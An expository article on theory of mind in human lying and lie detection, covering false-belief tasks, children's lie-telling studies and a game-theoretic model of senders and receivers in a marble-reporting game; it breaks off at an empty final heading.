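# Theory of Mind in Lying and Lie Detection

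## What do theory of mind, orders of belief and deception mean?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and to use these to predict what they will do. Psychologists also call it mentalising or mindreading. The name comes from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have the ability. It is a "theory" in the loose sense that people cannot see each other's beliefs and have to infer them from what others say and do.

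Lying seems to require theory of mind. A liar wants someone else to hold a false belief, and so has to work out what that person believes now and what would change it. A suspicious listener has to work out why the speaker, given what she wants, would say what she said. Whether both tasks use the same ability depends partly on what "theory of mind" and "deception" mean, and researchers do not all use these terms in the same way.

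### False beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. In the version used in *Shall I Trust You?*, a study of children's trust in robots, a child hears a story about two siblings playing with a ball. One of them, a girl, puts the ball in a box and leaves the room. The other moves it to a basket and goes away. The girl then comes back and wants to play, and the experimenter asks where she will look first. The right answer is the box, where she still believes the ball is. A child who reports the ball's actual location will say the basket. The experimenter also asks where the girl put the ball and where it is now, because a child who has lost track of the story could fail despite understanding false beliefs. Children start to pass at around four.

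To pass, the child needs a first-order belief attribution, a thought of the form "she believes that the ball is in the box". A second-order attribution adds another layer, as in "he believes that she believes that the ball is in the box". A small change to the plot can test for this. In the story used in *Normal Performance in Non-Visual Social Cognition Tasks in Women with Turner Syndrome*, the person who leaves the room peeks back and sees the object move, and the mover does not notice. If the girl does the same, she knows that the ball is in the basket, but her brother expects her to look in the box. To get this right, the child has to set aside both the real location and the girl's true belief about it.

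*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) defines a person's order as the number of times she can switch to another mind's perspective. A thought about an object alone, such as a ball, is order zero. If Amy knows that Ben knows that Amy knows about a surprise party, she is reasoning at order two. "Higher-order" means order two or above.

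### Lies and their neighbours

Suppose Ann hides a coin in the left of two boxes and tells Ben where it is. Ben may open one box. If he finds the coin, he keeps it. Otherwise, Ann does.

Ann says "right". That is a lie, meaning a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the listener will believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a similar definition as the traditional one. Whether Ann lies depends on what she believes, so if somebody has secretly moved the coin to the right-hand box, her statement is true and she has still lied. Sartre wrote a short story about such a lie, in which a prisoner sends his captors to a cemetery where he is sure his comrade is not hiding, and the comrade turns out to be there.

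Deception means intentionally leading another person to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. An attempt counts as deception only if it succeeds, so if Ben doesn't believe Ann's lie, she has lied to him but has not deceived him.

She can also mislead Ben without lying. Suppose she put the coin in the right-hand box this morning and moved it at noon. If she says, "I put it in the right-hand box this morning," she is telling the truth, but Ben will probably look in the wrong box. Philosophers call this paltering. Some count it as lying, but separating the two makes it easier to see what each requires of the speaker.

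If Ann conceals something just by refusing to answer, Ben is left ignorant rather than mistaken. The philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant is deception. But silence can certainly deceive when the listener expects an answer. *Editors’ Review and Introduction* (van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge, 2020) gives the example of a card player who holds the Queen of Hearts and says nothing when another player asks who has it.

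In a double bluff, Ann tells the truth, expecting Ben to disbelieve it. She says "left", and Ben suspects a trick and opens the right-hand box. An old joke about two travellers uses the same logic. Pavel says he is going to Pinsk. Trofim knows that this is true, but calls Pavel a liar for saying it only to make him think Pavel was going to Minsk. Pavel's statement is truthful, so it cannot be a lie, but it would have been a deception if he had meant Trofim to think he was going to Minsk and Trofim had believed it.

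Now suppose that Ann has forgotten which box she used and says "right" because she believes it. Ben opens an empty box, just as he would have after a lie. But Ann wanted him to believe something true, so she has not lied to him, deceived him or concealed anything. To tell this mistake from a lie, Ben has to judge what Ann believed when she spoke, because checking the boxes shows only that her statement was false.

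Some cases are hard to classify. A defendant facing overwhelming evidence may say "I did not do it" with no hope of being believed, and several philosophers call that a lie even though he does not intend to deceive anyone. In another case from the encyclopedia, a crime boss tells a henchman, whom he suspects of being an informant, that the organisation has no informants. The boss does not expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss believes it. On the traditional definition this is not a lie, but it is an attempt to deceive the henchman by giving him a false belief about what the boss believes.

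### The coin game at four orders

What Ann should say depends on how Ben will interpret it, and how Ben should interpret it depends on why Ann said it. To keep this reasoning from continuing forever, we assume that each player expects the other to reason exactly one order less deeply than they do, and that they play only once.

| Order | Ann, with the coin in the left box | Ben, after Ann names a box |
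|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thinks only about the coin. Says "left". | Treats her words as a fact about the boxes. Opens the box she named. |
| 1 | "Ben will believe what I say." Says "right". | "Ann believes that the coin is there." Opens the box she named. |
| 2 | "Ben thinks that I believe what I say." Says "right". | "Ann wants me to believe that the coin is there." Opens the other box. |
| 3 | "Ben thinks that I want him to believe me." Says "left". | "Ann thinks that I take her to be sincere." Opens the other box. |

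Ann's ordinary lie appears at order one and her double bluff at order three. *Theory of Mind, Personal Epistemology, and Science Learning*, a study of Greek schoolchildren, likewise uses a "Double Bluff" story as a third-order task. (Some psychologists call double bluffing "second-order lying", which is a different count.)

In the order-one row, Ben does the same thing as at order zero, but he can now recognise that Ann could be mistaken. If he had watched the coin move while she was out of the room, he would know to ignore her. He still cannot suspect her of deceiving him. When he opens the right-hand box and finds it empty, he can only conclude that she made a mistake, because his model of her does not include reasoning about his beliefs. More generally, as Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) point out in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, an agent in a recursive model of this kind cannot correctly model another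 that reasons more deeply than itself.

Pairing Ann and Ben at different orders shows why a deceiver has to anticipate the target's reasoning. Ann's lie beats Ben at order zero or one but fails when he reasons at order two or three. Her double bluff fools him at order two or three but gives him the coin at order zero or one, so the deepest reasoner in the table loses to the shallowest. Ben can also reason too deeply. At order two, he opens the wrong box when Ann tells him the truth with no intent to deceive.

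Leng, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a very similar game in *Sophisticated Deception in Junior Middle School Students*. Sixteen pupils aged 12 to 14 each saw a triangle or a square and reported one or the other to an opponent behind a curtain. They gained three points when the opponent guessed wrong and lost three when she guessed right. When free to choose, they lied on about 58 of 102 trials and won about 53% of the time, close to chance. When the computer told them whether to lie, they were faster at telling the truth than lying (1,361 against 1,530 milliseconds). This difference disappeared when they chose for themselves, which fits the idea that the extra work lies in guessing what the opponent will believe, though the sample was very small.

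In this experiment and many others, we cannot infer a player's order of belief from her move. If Ben has opened the opposite box in every earlier round, Ann can learn to say "left" from his habits alone, without thinking about his beliefs.

### Ways of counting depth

In most simulations, order zero means that kind of habit-learning. In *Theory of mind in the Mod game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij describe an order-zero agent that tracks how often its opponents make each move and picks the best reply, with no notion that they want anything. An order-one agent assumes that its opponents choose their moves this way, and picks the best reply to the moves it expects from them.

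Economists count differently. In a cognitive hierarchy, players reason to different finite depths, and each assumes that the others reason less deeply. The count starts from a player who does no strategic reasoning, so predicting others' behaviour and responding to it is one step. A third convention counts depth of mentalising, which is the number of nested models of other agents that an agent can use, and often starts at minus one.

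| What the agent works with | Order of theory of mind | Steps in a cognitive hierarchy | Depth of mentalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model of the other player | – | 0 | −1 |
| A prediction of the other's behaviour | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A model of the other as someone who predicts in turn | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One more layer | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Two more layers | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The rows line up only roughly. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulate players who bargain over a sum of money. At depth minus one, the player making the offers simply offers less after an acceptance and more after a refusal. At depth zero, the player receiving the offers infers what sort of person is making them, including the least that person would settle for. This player is attributing a preference, which de Weerd's order-zero agent never does.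 The coin game also fits only loosely. It has a single round, so Ann at order zero has no past behaviour on which to base a prediction, and she is closer to the top row.

Confusing steps with orders of theory of mind can distort comparisons between results. An often-cited estimate puts people's average across a range of games at 1.5 steps. De Weerd and colleagues interpret that as approximately first-order theory of mind, but a reader who treated steps as orders would place people halfway between first and second order.

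### One ability for both sides?

In 2007, Talwar, Gordon and Lee described lying as theory of mind in action, a line that van Ditmarsch and colleagues quote. Top and colleagues go further and list both deceiving and detecting deception among the things that higher orders improve. The underlying idea that one ability serves both liar and detector combines three claims, and some of them could be true without the others.

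One claim is that liars and people who detect lies need theory of mind. For liars this is partly true by definition. If a lie is a statement made so that someone will believe it, then a speaker with no idea of belief cannot tell one, even if she says false things for gain. Researchers still need experiments to find out whether people who say false things for gain are thinking about beliefs. No definition settles whether detectors need theory of mind. If Ann lies to Ben about what is in a box, he can look inside and find out that what she said was false without using theory of mind, but he needs it to tell her lie from an honest mistake. According to truth-default theory, which holds that people take statements as honest unless something prompts suspicion, most lies are discovered afterwards, through confessions or new evidence.

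More theory of mind does not always help. "More" can mean deeper nesting or better guesses at the same depth, and one can come without the other. Deeper nesting alone can hurt, as Ann's wasted double bluff shows. Simulated agents usually avoid this by keeping their shallower models and using whichever model has predicted best so far. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) found that agents with this safeguard made clear gains from first- and second-order reasoning in four competitive games, but gained little more from the third order. Among the pupils in the triangle-and-square game, scores on two mindreading tests had no significant correlation with success at deceiving, but a sample of sixteen could have revealed only a strong correlation.

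The last is that theory of mind helps liars and lie detectors equally, which the coin game gives some reason to doubt. Ann benefits from moving from order zero to order one, but Ben is just as easy to fool at order one and only becomes suspicious at order two. This difference arises because, at order zero, Ann tells the truth and Ben believes her. If Ben instead started by distrusting everybody, he would need no theory of mind to escape Ann's lie, but he would lose the coin whenever she was honest.

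## Does learning to attribute beliefs lead children to lie?

Children begin to lie at around two or three, a year or more before most of them pass a false-belief task. These early lies are often simple denials, and lying to win a game comes later. Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) excluded children under four from an experiment on planting false beliefs, because children that young usually need extensive training before they deceive an opponent systematically.

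Strategic lying and false-belief understanding appear at about the same age. One might make the other possible, but four-year-olds also talk better, remember more and control themselves better than three-year-olds. The clearest way to find out is to teach some children about beliefs and see whether they start to lie.

### The training experiment

Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) tested this with three-year-olds in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*. They began with a game in which the child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and always chose the cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by lying. Each child had also chosen a favourite sticker, which she could keep only if she won ten candies.

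According to *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, an Association for Psychological Science press release on the experiment, the researchers continued only with 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds, losing the candy every time. They randomly assigned these children to two groups, and both had six sessions, one every other day.

The training group worked on tasks about what people know and believe. In one task, a child saw a pencil box and said what she thought was in it. The experimenter opened it to show something else inside, then asked what another person, who had not looked inside, would think it held. The control group worked on physical concepts and quantities.

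After the sessions, the trained children improved on theory-of-mind tasks and the control children did not. The trained children also lied more when they played the hiding game again. South Carolina Public Radio's *Is Your 4-Year-Old A Liar?* (2015), an article by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, reports that the trained children lied in about six of ten rounds on average, and the controls in fewer than two. The difference remained a month later.

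This is good evidence that the training led children to lie. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start, and children in both groups lost candies by telling the truth. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the training mattered. With the pencil box, children learn that other people can hold false beliefs, but they also practise holding back an answer they know to be true, which is a separate skill that helps with lying. Ding and colleagues argue that the children were not just repeating what they had memorised, because they applied what they had learned to a new problem and were still doing so a month later.

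Lombrozo also takes the result to support the idea that a basic theory of mind is a prerequisite for verbal deception. I think the design does not establish this stronger claim. Children lied more after learning about beliefs, which shows that such learning is one way to start lying. To show that it is necessary, the researchers would have needed evidence that children without a basic theory of mind do not lie, but the control children, whose theory-of-mind scores had not improved, apparently told a few lies too.

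In a second training experiment, with older children, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used conversations to train nine- and ten-year-olds in more advanced reasoning about minds (*Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*). The trained children told more prosocial lies, which are meant to spare someone's feelings, but the effect had disappeared six months later. Theory-of-mind training generally seems to work. In *Training Children's Theory-of-Mind*, Hofmann, Doan and colleagues (2016) pooled controlled studies and found that training raised theory-of-mind scores by about three-quarters of a standard deviation more than control activities did.

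### How strong is the link among children in general?

Ding and colleagues chose children who had never lied in the game. Two meta-analyses from 2021 covered a much wider range of children, most of whom had received no training.

*Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of .23 between theory of mind and lying. *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (Sai, Shang and colleagues, 2021) pooled 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19 and found a correlation of .17. It also found a correlation of .13 between lying and executive function, the skills, including self-control and working memory, that people use to manage their thoughts and actions. The two teams searched much of the same literature, so their results are not independent.

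These correlations are small. Squaring them gives the share of the variation in lying that goes along with variation in the other ability, which is about 5% for Lee and Imuta's estimate, 3% for Sai and colleagues' and less than 2% for executive function. If scores for theory of mind and lying both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .23 means that about 57 of every 100 children in the top half for theory of mind would also be in the top half for lying, compared with 50 if there were no correlation.

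The correlation is small even though training tripled the number of lies, probably in part because ability matters most to children who don't yet have it. A ten-year-old who understands false beliefs may still tell the truth because she thinks lying is wrong or expects to be caught, so her score on a lying task measures her willingness more than her skill. Short tests of young children are also noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero.

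Lee and Imuta checked whether the link between theory of mind and lying varied across understanding lies, telling them when prompted, telling them spontaneously, and maintaining them afterwards. Theory of mind was related to all four, most strongly to maintaining lies and most weakly to telling them spontaneously. First-order theory of mind had a stronger link with lying than second-order did.

Neither the type of lie (selfish or kind) nor the children's culture (collectivist or individualist) made a significant difference. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is consistent with the first result. It adapted the hiding game so that 109 Chinese preschoolers could lie to win something for another person, and found that these lies were also related to false-belief understanding.

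### Which comes first?

If understanding beliefs leads children to lie, then children who understand beliefs early should go on to lie more. Researchers have tested this by following the same children over time, and their results conflict.

The clearest support comes from *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children* (Wang, Gao and Shao, 2024). The researchers tested 104 children in eastern China, aged four and a half on average, three times at four-month intervals. In ten rounds of a hiding game with stickers, the children lied on average about four times at the first test and seven times at each of the others. After adjusting for earlier lying, age, gender, siblings, family background, language and self-control, a child who scored one standard deviation higher on false-belief tasks lied about a quarter of a standard deviation more at the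 next test. Earlier lying did not predict later false-belief understanding.

These findings call for caution because the children's false-belief scores never correlated significantly with their lying at the same session. The link appears only with a delay. The experimenters also always gave the false-belief tasks just before the hiding game, which may have prompted some children to think about beliefs when they played.

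Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) followed 97 slightly younger Chinese children in the same way and found that false-belief understanding did not predict later lying, but two simpler abilities did. These were understanding that people can want different things and understanding that someone who has not seen something may not know about it. Self-control also predicted lying, although Wang and colleagues describe its effect, and that of understanding knowledge, as marginal. They also report that Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman, who tested children at four and again at six, found no association between lying and either theory of mind or executive function, whether at a single age or over time.

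We should expect some of this disagreement with samples of this size. If the true correlation is .17, a study of 100 children will find a statistically significant correlation only about 40% of the time. Researchers would need about 270 children to find one 80% of the time. So a null result from 100 children is weak evidence against a link, but a positive result from 100 is less reliable than it looks.

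Zhao and colleagues' result raises the possibility that a child can win the hiding game without thinking about false beliefs. She may only need to understand that the experimenter wants the candy and doesn't know where it is. Wang and colleagues reply that understanding someone's ignorance is not enough, because a lie is meant to create a false belief. That is true of a lie in the full sense, but pointing to the wrong cup wins the candy whether or not the child is thinking about creating a false belief.

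Lying may also help children understand beliefs. In 2018, Ding, Heyman and colleagues taught children to deceive in a hiding game and found that their theory of mind improved. Wang and colleagues note that the children were tested only a day after the four days of training ended, and suspect that practice at taking another person's perspective gave them a short-lived boost. The effect of the 2015 training lasted a month, so the evidence is stronger that understanding beliefs leads to lying than the reverse, though both could be true.

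### Self-control and learned tricks

A child who wants to lie about where she hid the candy has to stop herself from pointing to it. Some three-year-olds may understand that the experimenter could be fooled and still blurt out the truth. In Vendeville's *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits*, Kang Lee, who worked on both Ding experiments, names self-control and theory of mind as the two skills needed to lie.

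Self-control doesn't seem to account for the role of theory of mind in lying. Wang and colleagues measured self-control with a game of Simon Says, in which children must keep still unless the instruction begins with those words. False-belief understanding still predicted later lying after they adjusted for the scores. Sai and colleagues' estimate for executive function is also a little smaller than their estimate for theory of mind. Self-control and theory of mind are harder to separate in the training experiment because false-belief tasks exercise both.

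A more basic objection is that young children's lies may not involve beliefs. Jean Piaget thought that many early falsehoods were not real deceptions, because the child did not intend to mislead anyone. A two-year-old may say "I didn't do it" because it has got her out of trouble before, without knowing that it works by changing what her mother believes.

The hiding game is open to the same objection. The experimenter always chooses the cup that the child points to, so a child could learn by trial and error that pointing to the empty one wins. Children do work out how to deceive just by playing. In Neuroscience News' *Watching Children Learn How to Lie*, a researcher describes inviting young children to play a simple game to watch them discover deception, which most do at about three and a half. Quartz's *Psychologists say kids with the skills to succeed in life are better at lying too* quotes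 researchers' conclusion that many children in a competitive game "quickly and spontaneously discovered deception".

Trial and error alone cannot explain the 2015 result, because the control children had the same chance to learn from the game and mostly did not. The training might still have worked by making the trick easier to discover. A child who had just learned that people can be wrong may have noticed sooner why pointing to the empty cup was effective.

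Early lies can also support the opposite conclusion, that young children understand more than the standard tests show. Heinrich (2021) points out that false-belief tasks capture reflective answers given outside any real interaction, and argues that lying is a more natural test because the child has to influence what another person does. On this view, a child who fails a false-belief task but lies well may already understand beliefs.

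One way to decide between these interpretations is to test whether a child's lies depend on what the listener knows. A child who has merely learned a trick should use it on everyone, even someone who watched her hide the candy, whereas a child who understands beliefs should see no point in lying to that person. Another way is to ask a question that her learned denial doesn't answer.

### Keeping up a lie

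Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee used this second approach in a series of experiments with a forbidden toy. The experimenter asks a child to guess what a hidden toy is, tells her not to peek, and leaves the room. Most children peek, and most of those who peek deny it. The experimenter then asks what the child thinks the toy is, and why.

A child who has just denied peeking at a toy often names it straight away when asked what it is. Her denial was only one word long and could have been a habit, but naming the toy reveals knowledge that a child who had not peeked would not have. Psychologists call this semantic leakage.

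To avoid exposing her lie, the child has to remember that the experimenter believes she has not seen the toy and will therefore expect her not to know what it is. This takes second-order reasoning. She then has to say something that fits the experimenter's belief, such as "I don't know" or a plausible wrong guess. If she names the toy, she needs an innocent reason for knowing it, for instance that she recognised it from a sound.

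In an experiment published in 2008 with children aged three to eight, Talwar and Lee found that the first denial was related to first-order belief understanding and self-control, while maintaining the lie was related to second-order belief understanding. This helps to explain why Lee and Imuta found the strongest link with theory of mind for maintaining lies, and why Sai and colleagues found that executive function was more closely related to maintaining a lie than to first telling it. To maintain a lie, a child has to keep track of two versions of events and avoid revealing the true one.

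Lee and Imuta found a weaker overall link with lying for second-order theory of mind than for first-order. This is a little surprising, but the comparison covers all kinds of lying, most of which don't need second-order reasoning. Researchers also tend to give second-order tests to older children, many of whom can already lie when they want to.

Sometimes a liar has to explain physical evidence. In *When All Signs Point to You*, Evans, Xu and Lee (2011) left 247 Chinese children aged three to five alone with a cup and asked them not to lift it to peek inside. Lifting the cup left signs that a child had peeked, and a good lie had to explain those signs, which a flat denial would not do. To tell such a lie, the child had to consider what the experimenter would see on returning and what he would conclude from it.

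### Telling the truth to deceive

In all of these experiments, the adult starts out willing to believe the child. In *Children's second-order lying*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2018) adapted the hiding game to test children against an opponent who knows they are trying to deceive. Always pointing to the empty cup no longer works, so the child has to mix lies with double bluffs. The researchers concluded that young children can tell the truth to deceive, and Leng and colleagues cite research that puts this ability as early as age four.

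That seems too early if a double bluff needs third-order reasoning, as it did for Ann in the coin game. But Ann had to work out for herself that Ben would be suspicious. A child who already knows her opponent distrusts her has a much easier problem. "If I say left, he will think it's on the right" is a first-order thought, and she can act on it without knowing why he distrusts her. If he distrusts her every time, she could even learn to tell the truth by trial and error.

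Predicting when an opponent will be suspicious is harder. A child who has just fooled someone with a lie may expect him to be more careful next time and switch to the truth, but he may expect her to switch. Even the pupils in the triangle-and-square game did little better than chance at making such predictions.

### When do children begin to detect lies?

Suppose a child sees a candy go under the left cup and hears someone say it is under the right one. She knows the statement is false, but to tell whether it is a lie or a mistake, she has to work out what the speaker believes, which takes first-order belief attribution. Vendetti (2019) found that children who understood first-order false beliefs were better at identifying lies and truths. Their moral judgements of lies and the amount of punishment they thought a liar deserved were related to second-order understanding instead.

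Recognising a lie is harder when the child does not already know the truth. Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber studied this in 2009 with children aged three to five. The three-year-olds preferred to take information from a kind speaker rather than a nasty one, but this needs no understanding of deception. Children did not grasp until about four that what a known liar told them would be false. At around the same age, they began to infer from a speaker's intention to deceive them that the speaker was lying, and they kept getting better at this over the next two years.

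Children begin to see through simple lies at about the age when they begin to tell strategic ones. The evidence that theory of mind is responsible is weaker for detecting lies than for telling them. Vendetti's result is a correlation, and both skills could improve with age for other reasons. Ding and colleagues trained children in theory of mind and then measured how often they lied, not how well they spotted other people's lies.

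Children between four and seven can also predict whether someone else will recognize a lie. If an informant misreports where a sticker is, they expect someone who saw it being hidden to think the informant is lying. They are more likely to expect someone who did not see this to believe the informant. A child who can make this prediction about another person's lie can use the same reasoning to judge whether her own will work.

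## How do a liar and a listener reason about each other?

A man who exaggerates his height on a dating profile has to decide by how much. A few extra centimetres may win him more dates, but if he claims to be as tall as a basketball player, people will get suspicious. His readers have to decide whether to believe him, and they don't want to fall for a lie or accuse an honest man. Most experiments on adults have studied only the liar or only the listener. Researchers have let people lie with no risk of being caught, or have asked people to spot lies from cues such as facial expressions and pauses.

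In *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022) studied liars and listeners in a single game and modeled how each reasons about the other.

### The marble game

Two players look at a box of red and blue marbles. One, the sender, draws ten in private and reports how many are red, truthfully or not. The other, the receiver, either accepts the report or challenges it as a lie. In the basic version of the game, the sender earns points for red marbles and the receiver for blue ones.

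| | Receiver accepts a report of *r* | Receiver challenges a report of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| The report is true | Sender *r*, receiver 10 − *r* | Sender *r*, receiver 5 − *r* |
| The report is false | Sender *r*, receiver 10 − *r* | Sender −5, receiver 5 |

Each player tries to win by as many points as possible. If the receiver accepts a false report of seven, she ends the round four points behind. If she challenges it, she ends ten points ahead, a gain of 14. Challenging a true report leaves her five points worse off than accepting it. She should challenge a seven whenever she thinks there is more than a 26% chance that it is false. She has less to gain from challenging a two, so she should do that only if the chance is above 56%.

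Now suppose the sender has drawn four red marbles. If he truthfully reports four and the receiver accepts it, he ends up two points behind. Claiming seven puts him four points ahead if she believes him and ten behind if she doesn't. Assuming she would accept a four, he should claim seven only if the chance of a challenge is below 43%.

To play well, then, the receiver has to estimate how often senders lie, and the sender has to estimate how often receivers challenge.

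### How the two calculations feed each other

In the model, the receiver's expected value for challenging a report *r* is:

EV(challenge | r) ∝ Σₖ U(challenge, r, k) × S(r | k) × P(k)

The sum runs over every number *k* that the sender might really have drawn. P(k) is how often the box yields *k* red marbles, S(r | k) is how often she expects a sender who drew *k* to report *r*, and U is her payoff. She does the same sum for accepting the report and compares the two. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Both sums leave out the same divisor, so the comparison still works.)

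Suppose half the marbles are red and the sender reports drawing eight red ones. People draw exactly eight red marbles about 4% of the time, and three, four or five about 57% of the time. If everyone who draws eight says so, and one in ten of those who draw three, four or five also says eight, then more than half of the reports of eight are false, and the listener should challenge them.

The sender's expected value for reporting *r* when he has drawn *k* is:

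EV(r | k) ∝ U(accept, r, k) × R(accept | r) + U(challenge, r, k) × R(challenge | r)

Here U is his payoff, and R is how often he expects a receiver who hears *r* to accept or challenge it. He works this out for every number he could report, including the true one.

The two calculations are circular. The receiver needs S, which comes from the sender's calculation, and the sender needs R, which comes from the receiver's.

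The model also allows for mistakes. Players are more likely to choose an option with a higher expected value (EV), but they don't always choose the best one. Oey, Schachner and Vul's *Designing good deception* used an earlier version of the model, in which the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(α × EV). When α is zero, players choose at random, and as α grows, they choose the best option more often.

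### Why the reasoning can go round in circles

A smaller game shows what happens if each player keeps responding to the other. The sender tosses two coins and reports the number of heads. If the receiver accepts the report, the sender scores 0, 1 or 3 for reporting 0, 1 or 2 heads. If she challenges it, he scores nothing for a lie but still gets the full score for a true report. She challenges a report when she thinks it is more likely false than true, and accepts any report she didn't expect to hear.

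The reasoning starts with a sender who thinks the receiver challenges half of all reports at random. He expects a false 2 to earn him 1.5 on average, more than the 1 he would get for honestly reporting one head, so he always says 2.

A receiver who expects this knows that two coins both land heads only one time in four, so a claim of 2 is false three times in four. She challenges every 2 and accepts anything else.

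A sender who expects her to do that stops falsely claiming 2. If he has tossed no heads, he says 1, because she will accept it. Otherwise he tells the truth.

A receiver who expects this more modest liar accepts every report, because each is more likely to be true than false. A report of 2 is always true. A report of 1 is true two-thirds of the time and otherwise comes from a sender with no heads.

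But a sender who expects the listener to accept everything will always say 2, and the cycle restarts. The players never reach a pair of strategies where neither wants to change, however long they think.

### How a spread of depths stops the cycle

People who are trying to help each other don't usually get stuck in this circular reasoning, because they want the same outcome and their reasoning about each other tends to converge. For liars and lie detectors, Oey and colleagues avoided the problem by using a cognitive hierarchy. The players in the coin game reasoned in circles because each assumed that every opponent had reached exactly the same depth of reasoning. In a cognitive hierarchy, a player expects opponents to reason to different depths and chooses the best response to the whole mixture. For example, a sender expects some receivers to challenge at random, some to respond to a sender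 who expects random challenges, and some to reason further.

The mixture follows a Poisson distribution, in which the share of people who take *n* steps of reasoning is e^(−τ) × τⁿ / n!, where τ is the average number of steps. With an average of 1.5, about 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more. According to *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, this distribution follows from an assumption about working memory, that each step is harder than the one before. The number of people who take *n* steps is τ/n times the number who take one fewer, and this ratio falls as *n* grows.

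This stops the cycle in the coin example. A sender who expects random challenges counts as taking one step. A sender who takes two steps expects 40% of receivers to challenge at random and 60% to challenge every report of 2. A false 2 would earn him 0.6 on average and a false 1 would earn 0.8, so he says 1 if he has no heads, as before.

A receiver who expects a mixture of senders keeps challenging 2s. Previously she assumed that every sender had given up on false 2s, so she accepted everything. Now she expects 57% of senders to say 2 every time and 43% to be more modest, which makes a 2 false about 63% of the time. She should challenge every 2 as long as more than a third of senders always say it, and with an average of 1.5 steps that share never falls below 43%, however deeply she thinks. Since no receiver ever comes to accept everything, no sender goes back to always saying 2.

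If the average number of reasoning steps is higher, the players may change their strategies a few more times. When the average is three, a receiver who takes three steps accepts everything, and a sender who takes four goes back to always saying 2. After that, their strategies settle, because so few people reason to great depths that another layer hardly changes what anyone should expect.

Some direct evidence suggests that people think of their opponents in this way. Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, asked participants to predict how others had played a set of games. The participants often expected a few players to follow a naive strategy and others to play the best response to it. The exact spread of reasoning levels is less certain. Oey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually choose the average number of reasoning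 steps to fit people's behaviour, without checking it against how deeply real opponents reason.

### Simpler explanations

People might choose their lies without reasoning about the listener. One popular theory holds that people tell small lies because they want to keep thinking of themselves as honest, so their own conscience limits the size of their lies. Oey and colleagues built two versions of this theory. In one, everyone is equally averse to large lies and adds a little to the truth. In the other, some people never lie and the rest add a little.

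Senders may instead care about points but assume that receivers challenge at random. This assumption has some basis, because in most experiments people are barely better than chance at detecting lies. A sender who believes it has no reason to make his lies plausible, so when he lies, he should tell the lie that would earn him the most points.

A sender who reasons about the receiver would change the size of his lies when red marbles become more common. If the box is mostly red, the receiver will find a high number easier to believe, so he can get away with a bigger lie. The senders described above would not make this adjustment.

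Receivers could instead challenge any report that is unlikely by chance. If the box is half red, a receiver who did this would be as suspicious of a report of one red as of nine, even though a sender who earns points for red has no reason to falsely report only one.

### What changes the lies people tell and suspect?

In their first experiment, Oey and colleagues tested 212 students at the University of California, San Diego. Each student played 100 rounds online against a computer that they took for another person, switching between sender and receiver every round. The researchers randomly assigned each student a box in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the marbles were red. They also varied whether senders earned points for red marbles, which gave them a reason to overreport the red marbles they had drawn, or for blue ones, which gave them a reason to underreport the red.

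Senders lied more when the truth was worth less to them. With each extra red marble they drew, the odds of a lie fell by about a quarter when red marbles earned them points and rose by about 16% when blue marbles did. This counts against both conscience-based models, in which people are about equally tempted whatever they draw. It is consistent with the model in which the sender assumes random challenges, because that sender also has less to gain from lying when the truth is already good.

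The way the size of the lies changed with the box distinguishes him from the recursive model. The table gives the average false report of senders who had drawn five red marbles, and the report that receivers were most willing to accept.

| Red marbles in the box | Average lie, sender earns for red | Average lie, sender earns for blue | Most accepted report, receiver earns for blue | Most accepted report, receiver earns for red |
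|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.80 | 3.64 | 2.52 | 5.36 |
| 50% | 5.48 | 5.00 | 3.61 | 6.64 |
| 80% | 6.33 | 5.52 | 4.59 | 7.05 |

Under both scoring rules, senders claimed more red marbles when the box held more of them, as only the recursive model predicted. Receivers adjusted in the same direction and also took the sender's motives into account. When half the marbles in the box were red, receivers were most willing to accept a report of about 3.6 if the sender wanted a high number, and about 6.6 if the sender wanted a low one. A receiver who considered only chance would have been most willing to accept a report of five in both cases.

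The average false report of 4.80 in the table looks odd because it is slightly worse for the senders than the truth. These senders earned points for red and had drawn five red marbles from a box that was 20% red. The low average may be partly due to Oey and colleagues counting every false report as a lie, including accidental ones. The estimate also depends mostly on a line fitted to lower draws, because people draw five red marbles from such a box less than 3% of the time. The trend across boxes is more informative than any single value.

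The adjustments were also fairly small. Between the 20% and 80% boxes, the most likely draw rises from two marbles to eight, but the average lie and the most accepted report each rose by about two or less. Receivers considered the right factors when deciding what to challenge, but this doesn't show how often their decisions were correct.

### Could the players have learned the computer's habits?

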